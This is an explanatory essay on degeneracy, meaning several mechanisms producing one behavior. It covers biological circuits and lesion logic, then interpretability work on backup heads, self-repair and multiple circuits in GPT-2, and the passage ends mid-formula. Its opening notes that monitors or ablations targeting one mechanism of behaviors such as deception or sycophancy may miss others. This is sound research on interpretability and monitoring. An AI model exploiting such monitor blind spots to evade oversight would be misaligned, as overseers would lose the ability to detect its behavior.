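# Degeneracy in language models: when one behavior has several mechanisms

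## What is degeneracy, and what would it mean for a language model?

Degeneracy is a term from biology. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, defined it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output, and argued that it occurs at every level of living things, from genes to populations. The textbook example is the genetic code. A cell builds proteins by translating codons, three-letter strings of RNA, into amino acids, and most amino acids have more than one codon. For example, UCU and AGC both specify serine, even though they differ at all three positions.

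Some researchers have applied this idea to the internals of language models. A model may refuse a request, flatter its user, or output a falsehood that misleads someone. Engineers would like to find the mechanism behind each behavior, meaning the parts, connections and computation that produce it, so that they could monitor that mechanism or switch it off. This is harder if a behavior has several mechanisms, because a monitor built on one may miss the others, and disabling one may leave the behavior in place.

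### Degeneracy, redundancy and multifunctionality

Redundancy, strictly defined, means identical copies doing the same job. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of pacemaker cells, many of which generate the same heartbeat. Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010), in *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, contrast a twin-engine boat, whose propulsion is redundant, with a boat that has sails and oars, whose propulsion is degenerate. The sailor can use either sails or oars in a breeze and can still row in a flat calm, but bad fuel stops both engines.

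As the boat shows, degenerate elements are interchangeable under some conditions and behave differently under others. Edelman and Gally's short definition leaves this implicit, but Whitacre makes it explicit. He gives an example from metabolism, where a cell can process glucose through either glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway. Each pathway can substitute for the other if necessary, but their total effects on the cell differ. Even the two serine codons differ, since a mutation of one letter can turn UCU into a codon for proline, while AGC would need two. Someone who looked only at the finished protein would miss this difference, just as people will miss the differences in any degenerate system if they test it only under conditions where its elements behave the same.

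In multifunctionality, the converse of degeneracy, one element serves several functions. *Multistability and metastability* cites the fronto-parietal regions of the brain, which take part in multistable perception (seeing an unchanging picture flip between two interpretations) and in many other tasks. The two properties often occur together. In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) build multifunctionality into the definition of degeneracy, making it a many-to-many relation in which components overlap in some functions but not in others. Edelman and Gally's definition requires only different structures and a shared function. This weaker definition is more useful for language models, because researchers are usually trying to find out whether two mechanisms produce different behavior under new conditions.

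### The vocabulary of language-model internals

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position, the model carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at a single position. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it, so a later component can use the output of any earlier one. The numbers the model computes for a particular input are called activations, as distinct from its weights, or parameters, which training sets.

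The residual stream at one position is a vector with several thousand dimensions. A direction is a vector in the same space that researchers associate with a concept or behavior. They can obtain one, for example, by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. To compare two directions, they compute the cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Two random vectors with this many dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so 0.3 is low but well above chance.

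Researchers also find directions without choosing in advance what to look for. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite activations as combinations of a few components from a large dictionary. Each component is called an SAE latent. When people name a latent or direction, for example "deception", it becomes a labeled feature, and the name is their interpretation.

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. Its usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A good score means that the information is present in the activations, but it does not establish that the model uses it.

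Researchers test this by intervening in the model. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change the output. Ablation disables a component or removes a signal by setting it to zero, its average value, or its value on an unrelated input. Activation patching uses three runs: one on the original prompt, one on a version that lacks the relevant information, and one in which a single component's activation is copied from one of those runs into the other. The component is sufficient for the behavior in that setting if restoring its original activation brings the behavior back, and necessary if inserting the altered activation destroys it.

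Such interventions are the usual way to find a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of a model's components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of that performance it recovers when everything outside it is disabled. They stress that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how the researcher draws the graph, selects the connections and measures faithfulness. A circuit is therefore evidence about a mechanism, and two different circuits may reflect the same mechanism.

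### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Degeneracy, strictly speaking, is **the same output from different mechanisms**. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a clear example in how models copy text from earlier in a prompt. Using patching, they ranked every attention head by how much it raised the probability of the next token in a random string. They then ranked the heads again by how much each raised the probability of a later token in a multi-token word, which suggests that the head carries the whole word at once. The top heads in the first ranking (token heads) hardly overlapped with those in the second (concept heads). When they ablated the token heads in Meta's Llama-2-7b, the model failed to copy nonsense strings but could still translate words and supply synonyms and antonyms. Ablating the concept heads instead impaired those three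 tasks, but the model could still copy nonsense strings. It could copy ordinary English words after either ablation.

That last result shows that neither group is necessary for copying English, but the failures on nonsense and on translation show that the groups are not duplicates. They partly overlap, since a few heads score well in both roles, and how clearly they separate varies by model. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, but removing token heads had a less clear-cut effect in Pythia-6.9b.

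A **heterogeneous category** groups different outputs under one label. People call a model sycophantic when it tells the writer of a weak poem that the poem is superb, and also when it agrees with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If researchers found separate mechanisms behind these two replies, they would learn that the word "sycophancy" covers more than one thing. They would not have found degeneracy, because an inflated judgment and a false statement of fact are different outputs.

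**One mechanism with many outputs** is called multifunctionality. The copying study also found a possible example of this, in which the same group of concept heads supported translation, synonyms and antonyms. The ablation removed the heads as a group, so it doesn't show whether any single head serves all three tasks or whether different heads serve different tasks.

Which description fits a case depends on how finely one describes the output. After Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it had been able to copy word for word. If any rendering of the sentence's meaning counts as the same output, the concept heads perform the same function as the token heads, only less exactly, but if the exact words matter, the functions differ. Neither view is wrong, but an investigator has to choose one description of the output before counting mechanisms and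 keep to it, because otherwise the count can be arbitrary.

### Where the variety can lie

A model may use different mechanisms for the same behavior on different inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues deliberately built an example by training small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue meant that the correct answer was the token that had followed the query earlier in the prompt, and the other meant that the model had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. If the copied and memorized tokens were the same, the output alone would not reveal which rule had produced it. Because the mechanism can vary with the input, a probe trained on one kind of prompt may be useless on another.

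Mechanisms may also coexist on a single input, as the token and concept heads do when Llama-2-7b copies English words. If a researcher ablates (removes) one group of heads, the other may be enough to sustain the behavior, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the removed group had nothing to do with it. Researchers can also easily overcount coexisting mechanisms. In the Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted many circuits for one copying task that differed in structure but appeared to carry out the same computation.

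Finally, different models may produce the same behavior through different mechanisms. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a biological parallel in the pyloric network, a small neural circuit that produces the same rhythm in individual animals whose cells and synapses differ. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) works out a simple artificial case, in which two models add numbers on a clock with $p$ hours. They make identical predictions, each giving some probability to every possible answer. One model is a lookup table with a separate entry for each of the $p^2$ pairs of numbers, while the other applies a single shared rule to every pair. Each table entry is a set of $p$ probabilities that sum to 1, so $p-1$ of them can vary freely, and the whole table can change in $p^2(p-1)$ independent ways. The shared rule can change in only $p-1$ independent ways, because any change to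 it alters the answers to all pairs together. For a clock with seven hours, the table can change in 294 independent ways and the rule in 6. A small disturbance to the models' internals therefore distinguishes them, even though their predictions do not. The method compares mechanisms that the researcher has already specified and cannot recover an unknown one from predictions.

### Degeneracy as a property of weights

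"Degeneracy" has a second technical meaning in the study of neural networks, and the two are easy to mix up. In this other sense a network is degenerate if many settings of its parameters compute the same function. The simplest examples come from symmetry. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that one can permute the hidden units of a network, along with their connections, and leave its function unchanged. With ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, one can also double a unit's incoming weights (and its bias) and halve its outgoing ones. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a case from transformers. Two weight matrices in an attention head, $W_V$ and $W_O$, affect the output only through their product, so for any invertible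 matrix $M$,

$$(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V,$$

and there are infinitely many pairs of matrices for the same head. Anyone who tries to understand a model by inspecting individual weights may thus be studying accidents of one particular setting.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures this freedom with the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings that are near a solution and have a loss, or training error, within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. In the simplest case, $N_{\text{free}}$ of the $N$ parameters can vary without affecting the loss, and $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}(N - N_{\text{free}})$. For example, the model $f(x) = abx$ matches $6x$ whenever $ab = 6$. It has two parameters and one degree of freedom, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. *Bridging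 Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares a circuit to the wiring of a machine and the coefficient to how far the machine's parts can move without changing what it does.

A network can have this freedom without having spare weights or neurons. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" and counted how many directions in parameter space they had to keep to recover the student's performance. Each neuron added to the student brought 21 parameters. It raised the count by 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 beyond the teacher's width. Standard methods for pruning weights or neurons did not find this freedom, apparently because it lies in combinations of parameters spread across the network. On a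 handwritten-digit recognition task, the count kept rising with width, and both settings are much smaller than a language model, so the figures should not be applied to language models.

The two senses of degeneracy overlap but differ. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the mechanism, so degenerate weights are no evidence of multiple mechanisms. However, if two models with the same architecture compute the same function by different mechanisms, their weights must differ, so the function has at least two parameter settings. Lžičař's count is consistent with this distinction, because rewriting the parameters in a way that preserves the mechanism leaves the number of independent changes the same.

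Differences in weights, like differences between biological elements, can stay hidden until conditions change. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes two recurrent networks with different connections but identical internal activity and outputs. Adding noise to their inputs did not reveal the difference, but further training on a new task did.

The closest link between the two senses concerns weights that matter only on some inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that the learning coefficient describes degeneracy over the whole data distribution, and presents a method for finding directions in parameter space that one can ablate on part of the data. The weights of the token heads in Llama-2-7b seem to be an example, since the model can copy a list of English words without them but not a nonsense list.

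## How did neuroscience establish degeneracy, and how did it change the reading of lesions?

Neuroscience's best-known evidence for degeneracy also comes from varying the parameters of a network, in this case the pyloric circuit mentioned earlier. This circuit drives rhythmic contractions of the foregut in lobsters and crabs. It has few neurons, biologists know how they connect, and it normally produces a single stereotyped rhythm, so it is fairly easy to see how changing one part affects the whole.

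### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In a living lobster, a pacemaker group (one AB neuron and two PD neurons) fires a burst of spikes. The single LP neuron fires next, then the five to eight PY neurons, and the cycle repeats about every second and a half. The pacemaker's burst inhibits LP and PY, which rebound and fire when the inhibition wears off. LP rebounds first because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a fast synapse and inhibits PY mainly through a slow one.

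Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced this circuit to three model neurons (pacemaker, LP and PY) and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. The versions differed in their conductances, which measure how readily each type of ion channel passes current. Four of the synapses could take five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and the three synapses onto PY could take six. They simulated every combination:

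$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neurons}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

Of these circuits, 4,047,375 (20%) fired their bursts in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then used recordings of 99 lobsters to measure 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts. They kept only the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the mean on all 15, which left 452,516, or 2.2% of the total. These still included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses still appeared at every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of these circuits.

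Circuits with very similar output could still have widely different parameters. The team picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and looked for circuits within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 circuits respectively, and within each group the strengths of most synapses still varied over the whole range. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical voltage traces, every conductance plotted in the paper differs at least threefold.

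Still, nearly 98% of the combinations failed the strict test. A set of synapse strengths that gave a good rhythm with one trio of neurons could give an irregular one with another, so the rhythm depends on the combination of synapse strengths and neurons. For the same reason, averages can mislead. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* compares the problem to a machine that computes the square root of 4 and returns roughly 2 half the time and roughly −2 the other half. The average is close to 0, which is not a square root of 4. Likewise, the average conductances of many working circuits may describe a circuit that does not work.

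Whether these circuits have different mechanisms or one mechanism with different settings depends on the level of description. Prinz and colleagues describe the underlying mechanisms as widely disparate, and the circuits do differ in how particular channels and synapses produce the rhythm. But they included only pacemakers that burst on their own, and only LP and PY neurons that rebound after inhibition, so the successful circuits have a lot in common at the coarser level of how each neuron behaves.

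### Variation between real animals

A simulation can show which circuits would work, but not which ones lobsters have. Prinz and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the conductances of the same identifiable neuron differed severalfold from one animal to the next. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, later recordings confirmed that animals with these differences share a rhythm.

The rhythm is only approximately the same from animal to animal. In the 99 lobsters, the range within two standard deviations of the mean runs from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds per cycle. Researchers also disagree about how far the simulations carry over to animals. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically re-examine the conclusion that nature builds these circuits with widely varying parameters, rather than from a fixed blueprint that tightly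 controls each one. The severalfold differences count against a strict version of the blueprint, but real lobsters may still use only a small part of the range that works in the model.

### Circuits that match until conditions change

Circuits with matching rhythms can respond differently to the same disturbance, such as warming. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes work from Eve Marder's laboratory in which the rhythm stayed stable in some animals as the temperature rose, but not in others. Chemical reactions and ion channels respond to heat at different rates, so an animal's tolerance depends on its mix of them.

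The commentary imagines a researcher who gives many animals a drug that blocks one potassium current, in order to learn what the current does. The drug might weaken the rhythm in some animals and do nothing in others, and the average effect would describe neither group. In the 2004 models, three of the five LP neurons have that current and two lack it, so blocking it in LP alone would disturb some of the realistic circuits and leave others unchanged.

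A circuit's robustness also depends on the type of disturbance. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* started from 100 versions of a similar model, all with different parameters and similar output, and tested how well each withstood further changes. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels. Adding conditions to a comparison can also shrink the set of equivalent circuits. Prinz and colleagues point out that the living circuit has to keep working under various neuromodulators, chemicals that alter its neurons and synapses, and that this requirement might rule out many of their 452,516 circuits.

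### Measuring degeneracy with noise

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, made disturbance part of the definition. Their measure uses mutual information, the amount (in bits) by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a group of elements $S$ and an output $O$,

$$I(S;O) = H(S) + H(O) - H(S,O),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information has no direction, so a high value might only mean that the output influences the elements, or that something else drives both. To isolate the elements' own effect, the experimenter injects random noise into the group and measures how much information the group and the output then share. Call this $I^P$, with P for perturbation.

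Now take a system $X$ with $n$ elements, and average $I^P$ over all groups $X^k$ of $k$ elements. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give degeneracy in this form:

$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\langle I^P(X^k;O)\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,I^P(X;O)\right].$$

The second term is the share of the total that $k$ elements would have if each contributed equally and none overlapped. Degeneracy is high when small groups have much more influence than this. Redundancy, which Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, set out alongside it, is simpler. It adds up the influence of the single elements $x_j$ and subtracts the influence of the whole:

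$$R(X;O) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} I^P(x_j;O) - I^P(X;O).$$

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose there are three light switches. "Noise" means flipping a switch or leaving it alone with equal probability, while the others stay put.

| Wiring | Average $I^P$ for 1, 2 and 3 switches | $D$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch has its own lamp | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three switches flip one lamp | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
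| Switch A flips lamp 1, B flips lamp 2, C flips both | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |

With separate lamps, the switches' effects don't overlap, and both scores are zero. With a single lamp, every switch does the same thing. In the last arrangement, any two switches are enough to control both lamps, yet no two switches have the same effect, which is closer to what biologists mean by degeneracy. Its $D$ is the same as the single lamp's, and only its lower $R$ distinguishes the two, so a high degeneracy score needs to be read together with the redundancy score. Both formulas use only the elements' activity, so the researcher has to establish separately whether the elements differ in structure.

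The measure is hard to use on large systems. Albert and colleagues calculate that a network of 100 nodes has more than $10^{30}$ possible splits. Language models have far more than 100 components. Albert and colleagues add that the redundancy score is a single number and does not identify which elements overlap. Kocaoglu and Alexander found another problem in simulated networks of ten on/off nodes. Cutting connections raised the degeneracy score, apparently because an isolated node never changes and the formula counts that as robustness. When they made every node occasionally flip at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as one would expect.

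They also found that the largest contribution to degeneracy came when they perturbed about half the nodes. Their explanation is that the measure detects a shared function only if the noise reaches one of the structures that share it but not another. When the wiring is unknown, perturbing half the nodes is most likely to do this.

### What a lesion can miss

Brain damage is a much cruder disturbance, and researchers cannot choose where it occurs, but for a long time they relied on it to find out what each part of the brain does. They inferred that a region was necessary for a task if damage to it impaired the task, and unnecessary if the patient still performed normally. Degeneracy undermines the second inference in particular.

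Karl Lashley destroyed tissue throughout the cortex of rats without disrupting the functions he was studying, and concluded that all neurons are equivalent. *Degeneracy and natural selection*, an endnote to the book *How Emotions Are Made*, argues that he was instead observing degeneracy. The lesions alone can't show this, since a rat with spare identical copies of the tissue would also have kept those functions.

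The logic is clearest with two brain systems, A and B, and one task. The table shows the patient's performance under four hypotheses about how the brain does the task.

| Damage | Either A or B suffices | Only A does the task | The task needs both | A third system does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | intact | intact | intact | intact |
| A | intact | impaired | impaired | intact |
| B | intact | intact | impaired | intact |
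| A and B | impaired | impaired | impaired | intact |

If systems A and B are each sufficient for a task, patients with damage to only one of them perform normally. They would also perform normally if neither system were involved in the task, so a researcher needs a patient with damage to both to distinguish the two hypotheses. If three systems were each sufficient, even patients with damage to two of them would perform normally. Ablation studies of language models have the same problem when a backup component takes over from the one removed.

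Real deficits vary in degree, which can further hide the pattern. Suppose that each system alone gets 90% of trials right, that their errors are independent, and that the person succeeds whenever at least one system does. A healthy person then scores $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 99\%$. Losing either system lowers the score to 90%, a drop that is easy to miss in a small group of patients. Losing both lowers it to zero, a drop of 99 points. If the effects of the two lesions added up, the drop would be only 18 points. The excess is the sign that each system was compensating for the other.

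### Combining lesions with brain scans

Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, argue that scanning healthy people does not solve the problem, even though a scan shows which systems are active. If A and B are both active during the task, the scan looks the same whether either one would suffice or the task needs both. A system that comes into use only after damage will not appear in a healthy person's scan.

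They propose alternating between the two methods. The researcher first scans healthy volunteers to identify candidate regions, then finds patients who have lost some of those regions but can still do the task, and scans them while they do it. The regions still active in such a patient include a system sufficient for the task. The researcher next tests patients with damage to that system, and if they also succeed, their scans may reveal another sufficient system. This process repeats until the researcher finds a combination of lesions that abolishes the ability.

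An earlier study illustrates why both kinds of evidence are necessary. In *Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies of Neuropsychological Patients*, Price, Mummery and Moore (1999) compared judgments of similarity in meaning with judgments of physical size. In healthy people, the judgments of meaning activated left temporal, parietal and inferior frontal cortex. Damage to the temporal and parietal regions is known to impair understanding of meaning, so those two appear to be necessary. The scans of healthy people could not establish whether the frontal region was also necessary, because a region can be active during a task that does not require it.

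Degeneracy can also exist across people. In *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004) distinguish a brain that contains several systems, each sufficient for a task, from a population in which each person has only one sufficient system, but the system differs between people. If half of the population did a task with system A and the other half with system B, damage to A would abolish the ability in half of the patients and spare it in the rest. A researcher who averaged their scores might wrongly conclude that A contributes about half of each person's performance. Averaging scans of healthy people would also mislead, because it would show both systems active even though each person uses only one. Noppeney and colleagues therefore list differences between individuals, along with multiple lesions, among the ways to reveal degenerate systems.

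Recovery makes lesions harder to interpret, because a patient who performs well a year after a stroke may have had a second system all along, or the brain may have reorganized since. Barrett, in *Interpreting research on brain lesions*, suggests that reorganization may explain the abilities of one of two identical twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic disorder that can damage the amygdala. She counts this as degeneracy too, but it is weaker evidence about the undamaged brain, because the substitute may not have existed before the injury. Ablating part of a language model avoids this ambiguity as long as nobody retrains the model afterwards. The remaining weights stay fixed, so any component that compensates must already have been able to do so.

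### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists often compare two tasks. Suppose one patient fails at task X but does well at task Y. This might only mean that X is harder, so that any damage affects it first. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules out that explanation, because if a single process handled both tasks, the same task would be harder for both patients. This pair of cases is called a double dissociation, and Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* is the classic analysis of what one may infer from it.

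A double dissociation supports the conclusion that tasks X and Y depend on at least partly different parts of the brain, but it does not establish that they have nothing in common. X might need systems A and S, while Y needs B and S. Damage to A in one patient and B in another would still produce the double dissociation, and S would go unnoticed until a patient lost it and failed at both tasks.

In a degenerate brain, the absence of a dissociation is even weaker evidence that two tasks share a system. Suppose system A or B suffices for task X, and system C or D suffices for task Y. The tasks share no system, but damage to any one system impairs neither task, so a researcher could study patients with damage to each system in turn and never see a dissociation.

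A double dissociation can also mislead researchers about anatomy when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose one person uses system A for task X and system B for task Y, while another uses B for X and A for Y. The same damage to A will leave the first person unable to do X and the second unable to do Y. A researcher could correctly conclude that each person used different systems for the two tasks, but would be wrong to infer that the two had different lesions or that X has the same location in every brain.

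Double dissociation is still useful for studying degeneracy if researchers can find tasks on which the suspected systems differ. Suppose system A or system B alone is enough for task T, but only A can perform X and only B can perform Y. Damage to A then abolishes X, damage to B abolishes Y, and T survives either lesion alone. The results on X and Y show that A and B are not copies of each other, which results on T alone could not do. The ablations of Llama-2-7b described earlier fit this pattern, with copying nonsense as X, translation as Y and copying English as T. They don't show that copying English depends on either group of heads, since a third set of components might be enough. To test this, the experimenter removes both groups at once and checks whether the model can still copy English, as in the bottom row of the lesion table.

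## Does one task have one circuit inside a model?

Much of what researchers know about backup mechanisms in language models comes from one simple grammar task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), and it has since become the most common test case for finding circuits.

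### How researchers find a circuit

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. For GPT-2 small, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output along selected routes only. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but on one route they substituted the activation from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, that route had been carrying useful information about the names. They started with the heads that write directly to the output, worked backward, and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these detect that "John" occurs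 twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers", one of which is head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), lower the score of the name they attend to.

Later researchers automated the search. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviews four methods for selecting edges. ACDC starts at the output and removes edges one at a time, restoring an edge only if its removal changes the model's predictions by more than a set threshold. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP learn a mask, a set of on/off switches for the edges, by adjusting all the switches together until a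 small set of edges can do the task.

The methods also differ in what they substitute for a removed edge. Most use an average or the activation from an altered prompt, so the next component still receives fairly normal input. DiscoGP uses zero, and Chen and colleagues call a subgraph a "sheaf" if it can still do the task under this harsher test. Wang and colleagues had tried zeros and found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a fixed offset.

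### Backup heads and the hydra effect

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model, found that other heads were now writing the right name to the output, and called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like the name movers. Two had attended to both names equally and copied both, one had favored "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The first four are close to redundancy, while the others are closer to degeneracy because they behaved differently in the intact model.

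These backups exposed a gap in how researchers evaluate circuits. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either can do the task. $C_1$ alone would be perfectly faithful, but it would be only half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second criterion, completeness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit,

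$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage. In the example, taking $K = C_1$ leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still has $C_2$. Their own circuit did well when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched deliberately for bad cases, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is most of the model's full score of 3.56.

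They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't learn to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary. When they ablated a single attention layer while a model recalled facts, another attention layer often compensated, even in models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the leading token.

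That second finding suggests that some of the compensation happens without another component taking over the lost work. If a component normally pushes down the leading answer, it will push less when an ablation weakens that answer, so the output partly recovers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes two earlier discoveries of this effect: a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, and late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when a researcher ablates it. Rushing and Nanda, who found the neurons, also traced part of this "self-repair" to the model's final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream so that the remaining contributions can count for more when one is missing. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

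Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one, and that the mechanism is already at work before any ablation. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it along a scale $\lambda$. A value of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is the midpoint between true and false, and −1 is the signal for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

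$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Suppose that $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. In the intact model the component contributes −1, so it works against the verdict. When the core's signal is at the midpoint, it contributes +0.5. The component follows the same rule in both states, but someone who saw only these two states might think that a backup had switched on.

Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in the example. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the effects at two intermediate values, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On IOI, seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The proportions might differ elsewhere, because the components were selected for a readable connection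 to words for truth and falsehood, and the main task depends on a single output token.

A behavior's survival after an ablation is weak evidence of a second mechanism, since it may survive partly because an opposing effect has weakened. However, Ahmad and colleagues' equation allows for real alternative mechanisms. If a component still supports the right answer when the core's signal is neutral, it must get relevant information from elsewhere.

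### Every circuit in a tiny network

No one can check every possible circuit in GPT-2 small, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every one in a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", and accept either.

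They first ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. For each circuit that worked, they looked for interpretations that assign a logic gate to every neuron. Then they started from the two recipes above and searched the network for groups of neurons that could carry out each step.

| What they counted | Criterion that all of them met | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit gives the same answers as the full network | 85 |
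| Interpretations of these circuits | Each neuron's activation matches its gate, given the gates that feed into it | 45,543 (535.8 per circuit on average) |
| Placements of the two recipes | Changing a step in the recipe always has the same effect as changing the matching neurons | 159 |

Every explanation in the table has a perfect score on its criterion, so the criteria cannot show which one is correct. Both recipes had perfect placements, so the tests did not even show which algorithm the network used.

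Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and so do two interpretations that differ in only one gate, so these large numbers do not mean that the network has thousands of unrelated mechanisms. The counts are also incomplete because the interpretations leave out gates spread across several neurons.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is much wider than these networks but also learns many more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these trends how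 many explanations its behaviors would have.

A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness. When the task was simpler, networks tended to collapse to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits, so a network can have more circuits without having more pathways.

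### Two subgraphs of GPT-2 for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for multiple circuits in real language models. They wanted to challenge what they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the assumption that each function of a model has a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism. They first used DiscoGP to find one subgraph for IOI in GPT-2 small. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing the edges of the first subgraph, $R$. The second search minimized

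$$L_{\text{task}} + w_1 L_{\text{size}} + w_2 L_{\text{rest}} + \frac{w_3}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

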